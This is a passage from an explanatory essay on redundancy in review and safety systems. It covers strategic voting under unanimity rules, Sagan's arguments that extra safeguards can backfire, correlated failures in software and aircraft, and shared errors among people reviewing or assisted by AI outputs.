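The formulas also assume that reviewers vote the same way whatever the rule. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, criticizes earlier work on redundancy in government for treating agencies' actions as given. The best-known case of a rule changing votes comes from research on juries. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, argue that requiring a unanimous verdict can make a jury more likely to convict an innocent defendant. Conviction by such a jury corresponds to approval, so convicting an innocent defendant is a false approval and acquitting a guilty one is a false rejection.

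Under an all-must-approve rule, a reviewer's vote changes the result only if everyone else approves, since otherwise the output is blocked anyway. A reviewer who has doubts about an output and wants the group to make the right decision should therefore weigh those doubts as if all the others had approved. If the others are competent, their approval is strong evidence that the output is good. That evidence may outweigh the doubts, in which case the reviewer has reason to approve an output that looks bad.

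In the running example, adding a third reviewer is enough to change what a doubting reviewer should do. Suppose that a false approval does ten times as much harm as a false rejection, so a reviewer should approve only when the odds that an output is good exceed ten to one. With two reviewers, an output that one doubts and the other approves has odds of 5.6 to one of being good, so the doubter should still reject it. If a third reviewer also approves, the odds rise to 26.8 to one, and the doubter would do better to approve.

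But the other reviewers can reason in the same way, and if doubters always approved, an approval would mean nothing. Theorists therefore look for an equilibrium, a pattern of voting that no reviewer could improve on by changing only their own behavior. In this example, doubters approve 16% of the time with three reviewers, 46% with five and 72% with ten.

| Reviewers, all of whom must approve | False approvals if all follow their own judgment | False approvals if all vote strategically | False rejections if all vote strategically |
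|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | about 93 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1.8 | about 114 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 3.0 | about 121 |
| 10 | almost none | 4.1 | about 124 |

Once there are three reviewers, adding more increases both kinds of error. False approvals level off at about 5.2 instead of falling to zero, however many reviewers the organization adds. *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* calls the corresponding result for juries the "Jury Paradox". A society that worries most about convicting the innocent has reason to demand more votes for conviction, but requiring those votes may not protect the innocent any better.

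The strategic reviewers are compensating for a rule that is too strict given how they weigh the two errors. With three of them, strategic voting adds 1.4 false approvals but avoids 21 false rejections, which is worthwhile when a false approval is ten times as bad as a false rejection. Majority rule would serve them better, with about five false approvals and seven false rejections.

Sah and Stiglitz had considered strategic behavior in 1988 and concluded that reviewers would follow their own judgment under plausible conditions. They set aside the option of approving regardless of the evidence because an organization coordinating its reviewers would do better to drop such a reviewer and adjust the approval rule. But Feddersen and Pesendorfer's jurors choose for themselves and cannot shrink the jury or change its voting rule.

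Reviewers who work in sequence can show the same pattern. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* cites a proof by Dekel and Piccione that the same equilibrium can occur when jurors vote one after another. The reasoning may even be easier in an office, because the second reviewer knows that the first has approved everything in the queue. In the running example, a second reviewer would block about 53 outputs, 45 of which are good. A reviewer who gets regular feedback on those mistakes may become more lenient even without reasoning strategically.

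Laboratory experiments support part of the theory. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) had groups of three or six people make jury-like decisions. The researchers varied whether a conviction needed a majority or unanimity, and whether members could confer before voting. Under unanimity, a large fraction of participants voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their own information pointed to innocence. The model explained these individual votes well. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* describes later experiments with larger juries and a higher threshold of reasonable doubt. These again found strategic voting, though generally less than Feddersen and Pesendorfer predicted.

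An extra reviewer can still help when people vote strategically, if they do so rarely enough. If reviewers with doubts in a group of three approved 5% of the time instead of 16%, the group would let through about 0.7 bad outputs, compared with two for a pair.

Other parts of the procedure can also restore honest voting. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds mistrials and communication between jurors to the model, and identifies general conditions under which jurors have no reason to vote against their own judgment. Under those conditions, unanimity avoids errors better than any other rule. Allowing mistrials helps because a lone vote to acquit no longer frees the defendant. Similarly, a reviewer may be more willing to object if an objection sends an output back for another look than if it rejects the output permanently.

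Discussion helps if people reveal what they have seen, but the voting rule may also affect whether they do. In an interview for *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen, 2002), Feddersen said that unanimity does not seem to promote discussion as well as some people had thought.

The theory also assumes that reviewers weigh false approvals against false rejections the same way the organization does. If a manager investigates every bad output that reviewers approve but never counts the good ones they reject, reviewers have a reason to reject doubtful outputs, whatever their colleagues decide. A rule requiring every reviewer's approval would then produce fewer false approvals and more false rejections than the jury model predicts.

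## Sagan's case that redundancy can backfire

In Sah and Stiglitz's model, an extra reviewer can miss a bad output or block a good one, but cannot damage anything that worked before. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, argues that extra safeguards can cause such damage. A backup may fail in a way that brings down the rest of the system, and people who know they have a backup may become less careful.

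### Safeguards that cause accidents

Sagan built on normal accident theory, which grew out of the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In his encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow, who founded the theory, attributes the meltdown to four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one alone, but the four interacted in ways nobody had foreseen. The operators received correct but misleading readings, and they made matters worse by doing what they had been trained to do. More than half of the core melted.

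Perrow calls such accidents normal because they are inescapable, though rare, in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. A system is complex when its parts can affect one another in ways that designers and operators do not expect, and tightly coupled when a failure spreads before anyone can contain it. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly easy to understand. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since it can find a substitute for an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled.

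Engineers add backups and alarms to protect such systems, but these parts can also fail and interact with other parts. At the Fermi-1 reactor in 1966, two fuel assemblies partially melted because a piece of zirconium had broken off a structure in the reactor and blocked 97% of their coolant flow (Touran, 2022). Engineers had installed the zirconium in 1959 to limit the damage from a severe accident.

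A backup also needs a mechanism to decide when to use it. In 2005 a Boeing 777 leaving Perth, Australia, suddenly pitched upwards after an accelerometer failed. The aircraft had a spare, but Downer recounts that the designers had expected a broken accelerometer to give a reading of zero volts. This one gave a high voltage, which the computer misinterpreted. Duplicating the deciding mechanism doesn't solve the problem, because something would then have to choose between the duplicates.

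In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan examined accidents and near misses in the American nuclear forces using both Perrow's theory and the theory of high-reliability organizations, which came out of studies like the one of aircraft carriers. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the features Sagan found in the high-reliability literature, including leaders who prioritize safety, constant training, and independent channels of communication and decision. Perrow reports that Sagan found high-reliability theory inadequate.

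One of Sagan's cases concerns a radar at Thule, Greenland, that scanned for Soviet missiles and was therefore a likely first target in a war. The US Strategic Air Command kept a B-52 bomber flying above it. If the radar stopped reporting, headquarters could ask the crew whether the base had been destroyed or had only lost its communications. In 1968 the bomber crashed about seven miles from Thule, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2009). If it had hit the radar, the United States might have concluded that a nuclear attack had begun.

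Warning systems had given false alarms before. In a list of incidents that relies partly on Sagan's book, the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation says that the rising moon looked like a missile attack in the early days of long-range radar. According to Downer, Sagan found that false indications from safety devices and backup systems had nearly triggered nuclear wars.

These cases show that a safeguard can create a new danger, but not that it does more harm than good. The bomber over Thule was there to prevent a false alarm, since without it any long communications failure at the base might have looked like an attack. To judge whether the patrols made an accidental war more likely, one would need to know how often the crew could tell whether the base had been attacked, and how likely a bomber was to crash into the radar.

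Reviewers add a more mundane kind of complexity to an office. Suppose one reviewer approves an AI-written program, a second asks for a correction, and the corrected version goes out without returning to the first. The correction may contain an error that neither of them has seen. In the running example, a second reviewer cuts false approvals from ten per thousand outputs to two, so such mix-ups would have to let through more than eight bad outputs per thousand to outweigh the benefit. Perrow's theory suggests that they matter most where an approved output takes effect at once and nobody can withdraw it.

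### Failures that spread

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American officials rushed to put more guards at nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, published in *Risk Analysis*, Sagan (2004) warned that adding guards could increase the risks it was supposed to reduce. He described three ways this could happen: common-mode errors, social shirking and overcompensation.

Sagan uses aircraft engines to explain common-mode error. An extra engine can keep an aircraft flying if the others stop, but it can also explode or catch fire and destroy the aircraft. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes the passage, in which Sagan assumes for illustration that 40% of engine failures disable all the other engines too.

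Downer gives a version that is easy to calculate. Each engine has a one-in-ten chance of failing during a flight, one failure in ten destroys the aircraft, and the aircraft can otherwise fly on a single engine. With *n* engines, the chance of losing the aircraft is

1 − 0.99ⁿ + 0.09ⁿ.

The last term is the chance that every engine stops and none explodes, and it shrinks by 91% with each added engine. The rest of the formula is the chance that at least one engine explodes, which grows by almost a percentage point per engine. The table also shows the results if 40% of failures are destructive, as Sagan assumed, or if none are.

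| Engines | Loss if no failure is destructive | Loss if 10% of failures are destructive | Loss if 40% of failures are destructive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.8% | 8.2% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.0% | 11.5% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 3.9% | 15.1% |

Two engines are safest in the last two columns. With Sagan's 40%, three engines are more dangerous than one. Real engines are far more reliable than this, but Sagan reports that Boeing used the same kind of analysis when it gave its long-range 777 two engines instead of three or more.

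An accident in July 1989 showed that the danger is real. The tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded, and shrapnel cut all three hydraulic systems, which the designers had considered impossible. The two wing engines still provided ample thrust, but the crew could no longer control the aircraft properly.

Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, argues that Sagan overemphasized the pitfalls of redundancy. He divides related failures into those in which one part's failure induces another's, as in the DC-10, and those in which an external cause affects several parts, as when a 747 flew into volcanic ash. The difference matters for Sagan's argument because only failures that spread from one part to another can make an aircraft with four engines less safe than one with two. Extra engines do not help in an ash cloud, but they do not make the ash more dangerous.

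Likewise, when every reviewer must approve an output, shared blind spots can make a second reviewer useless, but they do not let more bad outputs through. A second reviewer can make things worse through a common-mode failure only if that person can do damage that the first cannot prevent. Sagan's example is an insider, a guard who is working with the attackers.

### People who know they have a backup

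Sagan's second mechanism is social shirking, or free-riding, in which people do less because they expect others to make up for it. Guards can do this because they know they have colleagues, unlike an aircraft engine, which has no awareness of the other engines. He points out that technical writing on reliability rarely considers shirking, because the theory of redundancy comes from machines.

Sagan gives an example in *On the Brink*, a book review in The American Scholar. In August 2007 the US Air Force accidentally loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a B-52 and flew them from North Dakota to Louisiana. The crew believed the missiles carried conventional weapons. Sagan writes that nobody double-checked because everyone assumed someone else would. The aircraft stood on runways at the two bases for a total of more than 24 hours without the special guards that nuclear weapons require.

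Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, sees the same problem in the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, apparently caused by switches installed upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in reviews of the spacecraft, and Norman suspects that they missed the error partly because there were so many of them. But the number of reviewers isn't enough to establish this, because a hundred diligent reviewers could also miss the error if they all relied on the same mistaken drawing.

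Norman adds that conscientious workers often bypass safeguards that get in the way of their jobs, for example by propping open a locked door with a wastebasket. A team with a deadline might similarly try to avoid a slow second review.

Sagan's third mechanism, overcompensation, is a form of risk compensation, in which people take more risk because they have added a safeguard. His main example is the Challenger launch. Each critical joint in the shuttle's booster rockets had two O-rings, so that the second would hold if hot gas burned through the first. According to Sagan, on the night before the launch, Morton Thiokol's four senior managers stopped supporting a postponement after a NASA official reminded them of the second ring. The cold stiffened both rings, and both failed.

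Landau and Chisholm drew almost the opposite lesson from the same accident. They blamed NASA for removing redundancy, while Sagan blames the managers for trusting it. The two accounts are compatible, because Landau and Chisholm were writing about independent checks on decisions and Sagan about duplicate parts in a rocket. NASA may have had too few checks and also trusted the duplicate parts too much.

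Sagan prefers this explanation to Diane Vaughan's account of the normalization of deviance because he thinks Vaughan does not explain why the engineers and managers followed the usual rules that night instead of demanding more time. The managers' own statements support him to some extent. One recalled that the engineers' doubts were about the first ring, and that the answer was that the second would seal. But NASA officials were also pressing Thiokol to prove that the launch was unsafe, and nobody can know whether the managers would have held out if the joint had contained a single ring. Perrow attributes Challenger to large, avoidable mistakes and does not count it as a normal accident.

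### How quickly free-riding cancels the benefit

Sagan illustrated free-riding with a simple calculation. A single guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off the effectiveness of everyone on the force. The engineer's formula for a parallel system, in which one success is enough, gives *n* independent guards of effectiveness *e* a joint effectiveness of

1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

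With two guards, each is 60% effective and the pair is 84% effective. With three, each is 45% effective and the group is 83% effective. With six, both figures fall to zero.

In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) made one change, multiplying everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 for each new guard instead of subtracting 15 points. He also tried 0.95, which represents milder free-riding. The table gives the joint effectiveness under each assumption and adds a multiplier of 0.80.

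| Guards | No free-riding | Sagan: subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.80 | Bunn: multiply by 0.85 | Bunn: multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 94% | 84% | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 98% | 83% | 86% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 99.6% | 76% | 86% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 56% | 84% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | almost 100% | 0% | 82% | 91% | 99% |

Sagan's force collapses because each added guard reduces every member's effectiveness by a fixed 15 points, which is a growing share of what remains. The second guard reduces it by a fifth, the fifth guard by half, and the sixth guard to zero. In Bunn's version, each added guard reduces effectiveness by the same proportion, so the loss shrinks from 11 points for the second guard to 6 for the sixth, and each of the six guards is still 33% effective.

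Bunn's first reduction is also smaller than Sagan's, since 15% of 75% is only 11 percentage points. Multiplying by 0.80 instead removes that difference, because two guards are then 60% effective each, as in Sagan's model. Joint effectiveness still doesn't collapse, but most of the gain from a larger force disappears. Joint effectiveness never rises above 86%, and six guards do slightly worse than two. Sagan's dramatic result therefore depends on the assumption of a fixed loss, but the more modest conclusion that guards beyond the second or third may add almost nothing still holds when the formula changes.

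Bunn considers the multiplicative model more plausible because many facilities employ large guard forces, and the people who run them evidently do not believe that effectiveness falls to zero after a handful of guards. Their belief is weak evidence against Sagan, who complains that people add guards without thinking about such effects, but a total collapse in effectiveness would be hard to overlook in an exercise.

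Little evidence supports the 75% and 15% figures. Institutional Investor's *fail safe operations failing to be safe* traces both to research on whether witnesses to a crime call the police. Unlike bystanders, guards have an assigned duty to act, and Bunn notes that there are no public data on how much guards free-ride.

Even so, the formula implies that two guards who free-ride are still better than one as long as each remains more than 50% effective. For the reviewers in the running example, who catch 80% of bad outputs when they work alone, the break-even point is about 55%. If Sagan's 15-point loss applied to them, two reviewers would let through about six bad outputs. That is three times as many as they would without free-riding, but still fewer than the ten that one reviewer lets through. Five reviewers would let through about 16, which is more than one reviewer does.

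### The replies to Sagan

*Risk Analysis* published several replies in the same issue, including Bunn's, Carroll's *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle* (2004) and Westrum's *Increasing the Number of Guards at Nuclear Power Plants* (2004). Bunn agreed that it is wrong to treat guards like machine parts that do not affect one another, and thought the point applied to almost any decision about how many people to assign to a critical task. But he stressed that Sagan had issued a warning, not advised against hiring more guards. Sagan's article shows that the size of a guard force needs careful thought, but a particular plant may still have too few guards.

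Bunn also suggested other ways a larger guard force could become less effective, particularly if it grows quickly. Existing guards may work longer hours and become tired. Managers may shorten training and background checks, or hold down pay to limit the cost. Interviews with guards and other evidence suggested that all of this was happening at some American nuclear plants after 2001. These problems come from how an organization expands, so it can avoid them by expanding more slowly or spending more. An office would have the same trouble if it doubled its reviews by giving the same reviewers twice as much to read.

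Adding people can also make each of them more effective. Some guards at American plants said they would probably run if terrorists attacked, because they were hopelessly outgunned and expected their colleagues to run too. A larger force might give them a reason to stay and fight. Bunn imagined a guard who is 10% effective alone and whose effectiveness grows by a fifth with each added colleague, up to a force of ten. In a force of nine, each guard is 43% effective, and together they are almost 100% effective. Similarly, a junior reviewer who is afraid to reject a senior colleague's work alone might do so with support.

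According to Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires*, George Apostolakis questioned whether extra guards are redundant in the engineer's sense, because one guard cannot necessarily do the whole job. A lone guard is not a complete defense against several armed attackers, so a second guard partly adds to the force and is only partly a backup. This criticism applies equally to Sagan's and Bunn's calculations, since both assume that one effective guard is enough. Reviewers fit this assumption better, because a single reviewer who notices an error and has a veto can stop a bad output alone.

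Carroll, in the same summary, thought the most important effect of redundancy was that it makes people feel safe. He recommended looking at how people operate a system as well as at the logic of its design. His point is close to Sagan's view of overcompensation. A design may call for two independent checks, but the people who carry them out may have come to treat one as a formality.

Bunn's most practical suggestion was to collect data from the mock attacks that American nuclear facilities already held, in which both sides used harmless weapons similar to those in laser tag. Researchers could compare the results for forces of different sizes. Bunn acknowledged a weakness in this method, since guards know when an exercise is taking place and free-riding is probably rarer when people know that someone is watching. He recommended that independent teams design the exercises, because guards would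 be reluctant to believe that they were shirking.

He also objected to measuring effectiveness as a single percentage. A force that reliably defeats three attackers may be useless against ten, so a larger force can be worth having even if the current one defeats three attackers nearly 100% of the time. Similarly, a catch rate of 80% depends on which errors the reviewers face. A third reviewer may add nothing against obvious mistakes but still help catch subtle ones.

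### A simulation of Sagan's three mechanisms

Since real attacks on nuclear sites are rare, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) used a computer simulation to study what happens when an organization keeps adding guards. In the model, managers hire more guards when the security they perceive is below the level they want. They start with eight guards and need ten. Without any of Sagan's mechanisms, the hiring closes the gap.

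Common-mode error, in the form of insiders who help the attackers, made the system backfire. Security rose at first, then fell before it reached the desired level. The managers responded by hiring still more guards, which added more insiders. Free-riding did not cause a backfire by itself, but it made this one worse because it made guards less effective, which led the managers to hire more of them.

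Both results depend heavily on the assumptions. Ghaffarzadegan assumed that managers could properly supervise ten guards and that the risk of infiltration would jump beyond that number. In the equations, going from ten guards to twelve raises the expected number of insiders from 0.005 to 0.12 and roughly doubles the attackers' strength. These numbers make a backfire hard to avoid. The simulation shows how Sagan's mechanism could produce a vicious circle, but not how likely one is.

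Free-riding, by contrast, had a limit. A guard's effectiveness fell to 70% when the force was 20% larger than necessary and to a minimum of 55% when it was twice as large as necessary. Under this assumption, 12 guards do less work than ten, but the organization can still get the work of ten by hiring about 17. Ghaffarzadegan notes that other formulas give the same pattern as long as effectiveness does not fall to zero. In Sagan's guard model it does fall to zero, so the simulation's result depends on the disputed shape of the curve.

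Risk compensation alone did not cause a backfire either. When managers felt secure, they opened more risky facilities and ran them harder, which created a need for more guards. When security fell, they cut back, and in the short run this reduced the effect of insiders. But over a longer period they kept expanding until they had used up their margin of safety. Even organizations that faced weak attackers eventually became vulnerable to insiders, though later than the others.

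Ghaffarzadegan then let the managers' capacity to supervise grow along with the guard force. With all three mechanisms still operating, security held up much better than when the managers only hired more guards.

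## Do reviewers miss the same errors?

Landau's arithmetic works only if reviewers miss errors independently, and Sagan doubts that they do. His exploding engine is an extreme case, in which one part's failure destroys the others. In a less extreme case, two careful reviewers who never speak to each other may both overlook a mistake because it is hard to see.

### Why working separately is not enough

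Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out the consequences for computer programs. Engineers hoped to make software more reliable by having several programmers write the same program separately and letting the computer accept the majority's answer. For each input *x*, let θ(*x*) be the proportion of programmers whose program would get it wrong. If two programmers work separately, both their programs fail on that input with probability θ(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is

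(average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is the product of the two programs' failure rates. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise the programs fail together at a higher rate than the product, even though neither programmer influenced the other.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If someone picks the condition at random and tosses both coins, each lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%.

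For reviewers, θ is the share of them who would miss a particular bad output. Suppose that 10% of bad outputs are invisible to everyone and that each reviewer still misses 20% overall. In the running example, five of the 50 bad outputs are then invisible, and each reviewer misses one in nine of the other 45. Two reviewers both miss

0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)² ≈ 11%

of the bad outputs, and three miss about 10%. The table compares the resulting false approvals with two other cases.

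| Reviewers, all of whom must approve | All errors equally hard | Half the errors missed 10% of the time, half 30% | One error in ten invisible, the rest equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 5.1 |

Every reviewer in the table catches 80% of bad outputs, so an office that knows only its reviewers' individual catch rates cannot tell which column describes it. Of the ten bad outputs that the first reviewer passes, a second reviewer catches eight if all errors are equally hard to spot, but 4.4 if one in ten of all bad outputs is invisible to every reviewer.

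The blind spot also makes extra reviewers less useful. At the review cost assumed earlier, adding a second reviewer is worthwhile only if a false approval does more harm than about 31 false rejections, up from 17. For a third reviewer, the threshold rises from 81 to about 260. Two approvals are also weaker evidence, making the odds that an output is good about 154 to one, compared with 429 to one if the reviewers err independently.

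When any one reviewer can approve an output, shared blind spots reduce false approvals. Both reviewers often miss the same bad outputs, so together they release about 14 instead of 18.

Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how much difficulty varies between inputs in real software, so they tried several invented patterns. In one, the average program failed on two inputs in 10,000, and no input caused more than a tenth of programs to fail. Bringing the majority's failure rate below one in a billion took 17 programs, compared with five if failures were independent. They also showed that if some inputs cause more than half of programs to fail, adding programs makes the majority more likely to be wrong on those inputs. A rule that requires every reviewer to approve avoids that problem.

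### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested this assumption by asking 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million cases and compared the answers with those of a program that had already undergone several million tests.

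Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as if they had failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the 45 faults appeared in more than one program. Several students, for example, checked whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring an angle, but remembered only one of the two angles that show it. A preliminary analysis found that each shared fault affected programs from both universities, so attending the same university did not explain the overlap. The most experienced programmer of real-time systems, who had worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, also made several of the same mistakes as others. When the researchers asked which parts of the problem were hardest, the students gave very similar answers.

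Knight and Leveson suggest that the overlap may also arise because compilers and tests remove unusual mistakes more easily, leaving the ones that reflect common misconceptions. Something similar could happen in an office, where the first reviewer removes the obvious errors and the second is left with a smaller set that is harder than average to catch.

The experiment showed that these programs did not fail independently, but it used only one small problem, and its authors stress that it does not show separate versions to be useless. In one respect the test favored independence, because the students had to produce their own solutions, whereas reviewers all read the same finished one.

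### Identical computers and a shared cloud

The European rocket Ariane 5 carried two identical units to measure its position and movement, one active and one ready to take over. On the rocket's first flight, in June 1996, both shut down about 37 seconds after the start of the ignition sequence, and the rocket veered off course and broke up. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) found that the backup had failed first, during the previous 72-millisecond data cycle, for the same reason as the active unit.

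Both units ran software written for the earlier Ariane 4. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster, and a number related to that speed became too large for the space the software had reserved for it. The calculation involving this number served no purpose after lift-off. The specification required a unit to shut down after such an error because the designers had planned for random hardware faults, which the other unit could handle. The hardware in both units was working, but they shared the same design mistake, so the second unit offered no protection against it.

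The people who checked the software were also prone to miss the same error. An analysis had identified seven variables that might cause such an error. Engineers protected four of them but not the other three, reasoning that those values could not grow too large. Project partners at several contractual levels agreed to this decision. They had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so anyone who checked the unit against that document lacked the evidence that would have exposed the mistake. *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's summary of the inquiry, notes that the program's tests and reviews had led to thousands of corrections, so the checkers were evidently finding other errors.

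The Boeing 747 that lost all four engines in 1982 did so because they had all taken in ash from Mount Galunggung, an Indonesian volcano, not because they shared a design fault that a better backup would have avoided. Another aircraft soon lost power in two engines the same way, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Volcanic Ash Clouds and Gases*. Until then, people in aviation had known ash mainly for scouring cockpit windows and blocking the tubes that measure airspeed.

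Four engines from four manufacturers might have done no better. Downer points out that designers of different systems usually share an idea of what counts as a normal environment, so the same unusual event strains all their designs. A 20-pound swan threatens any engine whose designers expected birds under four pounds. Similarly, a lawyer and an accountant may apply very different skills when reviewing a contract written by an AI system, yet both assume that the clauses it quotes exist.

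### What reviewers of AI outputs have in common

People who review an AI system's work start from the same text. A confused human writer often leaves signs of it, such as a clumsy paragraph or a missing reference, but a language model can produce a false claim as fluently as a true one. If the system also explains its answer, every reviewer reads the same argument before forming a view. And if its summary leaves out a relevant document, a second reviewer who reads only the summary won't notice the omission unless they already know about the document.

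Reviewers may also use AI tools, which tend to give similar answers. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forecast the answers to 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Reviewers who each consult a different company's model may therefore gain less independence than they expect.

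Newer models also overlap when they criticize scientific papers. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists assessed nearly 3,000 criticisms of 82 papers. Two AI reviewers of the same paper overlapped on 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' points had no counterpart in the human reviews. An AI tool can therefore help a human reviewer notice more, but two people who rely on such tools may notice the same things.

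Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, also found that AI-written reviews of a paper resemble each other more than human ones do. Their measure compares the content and wording of whole reviews, so it can't show how often the reviewers miss the same flaw.

None of this shows that people copy the models' errors. Spiro looked for such an effect in an expert online community's forecasts after ChatGPT's release and did not detect one. But the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size, and skilled forecasters are probably among the people least likely to defer to a model.

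*Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured shared errors among people who received the same AI advice. The researchers taught 336 medical trainees to judge from CT scans whether a growth in the lung was cancerous. Depending on their group, the trainees saw AI predictions while learning, while diagnosing 30 test scans, at both stages or at neither. The researchers then combined the answers of trainees within each group into imaginary committees of three that decided by majority, and compared each committee's accuracy with what it would have been if its members had erred independently.

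| AI help | Average accuracy of one trainee | Committee accuracy if errors were independent | Actual committee accuracy | Shortfall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 75.6% | 70.5% | 5.1 |
| In training only | 71.0% | 79.7% | 73.3% | 6.4 |
| During diagnosis only | 75.5% | 84.9% | 82.6% | 2.3 |
| At both stages | 81.3% | 90.8% | 88.8% | 2.0 |

Trainees without AI shared so many errors that a committee was barely better than one person. Learning from the AI's examples made individuals more accurate but increased the committee's shortfall. Seeing the AI's advice during diagnosis more than halved the shortfall, although one might expect giving everyone the same adviser to increase it.

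A likely explanation is that the AI corrected mistakes that most trainees would otherwise have made. It classified 25 of the 30 scans correctly, and when it was wrong, trainees who had help only during diagnosis rejected its answer about two-thirds of the time. A less accurate AI, or more trusting trainees, might have produced a different result. Trainees with help only during diagnosis were more accurate overall because they raised fewer false alarms, but they missed about 29% of the cancers, compared with 21% for trainees without help. The advice therefore made them worse safeguards if missed cancers are the errors that matter most.

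These trainees were diagnosing scans with an AI's help, whereas someone who reviews an AI-written report is judging the AI's own work. The experiment shows that getting the same advice doesn't necessarily lead people to make the same errors, but it didn't test what happens when one system produces both the advice and the work under review.

### Judging first and comparing afterwards

One way to protect independence is to have people decide before they see the AI's answer. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied a procedure called the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI system judge the same case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person breaks the tie without seeing the AI's advice. This amounts to a majority vote of three, with the third vote cast only when the first two differ.

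They compared the tree with the usual arrangement, in which the AI gives advice and one person decides. They used ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human judgments on skin cancer, colonoscopies, deepfake videos, news headlines, online reviews and how likely offenders were to be arrested again. The researchers reconstructed the tree's results by pairing people who had judged the same case without AI advice, so no group worked through the tree itself.

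The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled gain of 4.45 points. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. When the AI adviser also explained its answers, the tree did better in 11 of 16 comparisons and worse in three. All three came from a task in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People working alone were right only 51% of the time on that task, so a human tiebreaker was little better than chance.

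What happened in disagreements explains the gain:

| Situation | Person who received the AI's advice | Second person in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, first judgment wrong | Switched to the right answer 34% of the time | Chose the right answer 71% of the time |
| AI wrong, first judgment right | Kept the right answer 80% of the time | Chose the right answer 47% of the time |

People who received advice mostly stuck with their first opinion. This helped them when the AI was wrong but hurt them more often, because the AI was right in 77% of cases. Much of the tree's advantage therefore came from overcoming people's reluctance to change their minds, rather than from preventing them from copying the AI. The tree also used more human time, and the comparison does not show how well the advice arrangement would have worked with a second person.

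The tiebreakers' 47% is evidence that people and the AI tend to miss the same errors. On cases where the AI was wrong and another person was right, the tiebreakers agreed with the AI slightly more often than not, even though they had not seen its answer. The cases that misled the AI were evidently hard for people too, and Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts shared errors when both find the same cases difficult.

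The tree was about 10 points more accurate than the advice arrangement when the AI was right and 12 points less accurate when it was wrong. If those differences stayed the same, the tree would lose its advantage once the AI was right less than about 53% of the time. That threshold would be higher in an office where wrongly accepting the AI's answer does more harm than wrongly rejecting it. Under the tree, when the first person and the AI make the same mistake, no one else checks the answer before it is released.

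### Should the second reviewer see the first verdict?

*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) gives some reason to prefer blinded review, in which the second reviewer does not see the first reviewer's verdict. The paper uses data from a forecasting tournament in which some people worked in teams and could see their teammates' forecasts. Pairs of teammates were wrong together 1.15 times as often as pairs from different teams, after adjusting for question difficulty and forecaster accuracy. People may not have joined teams at random, so seeing each other's forecasts may not fully explain the difference.

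An earlier verdict can also mislead someone who interprets it sensibly but forgets where it came from. If the first reviewer and the AI tool both relied on the same summary, their agreement is closer to one piece of evidence than two. Bennouna (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, shows that a person who counts shared evidence twice can become less accurate when the AI becomes more capable. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) concludes that when a great deal of the evidence overlaps, such a person should either decide alone or leave the decision to the AI. But in the data Bennouna analyzed, people gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved.

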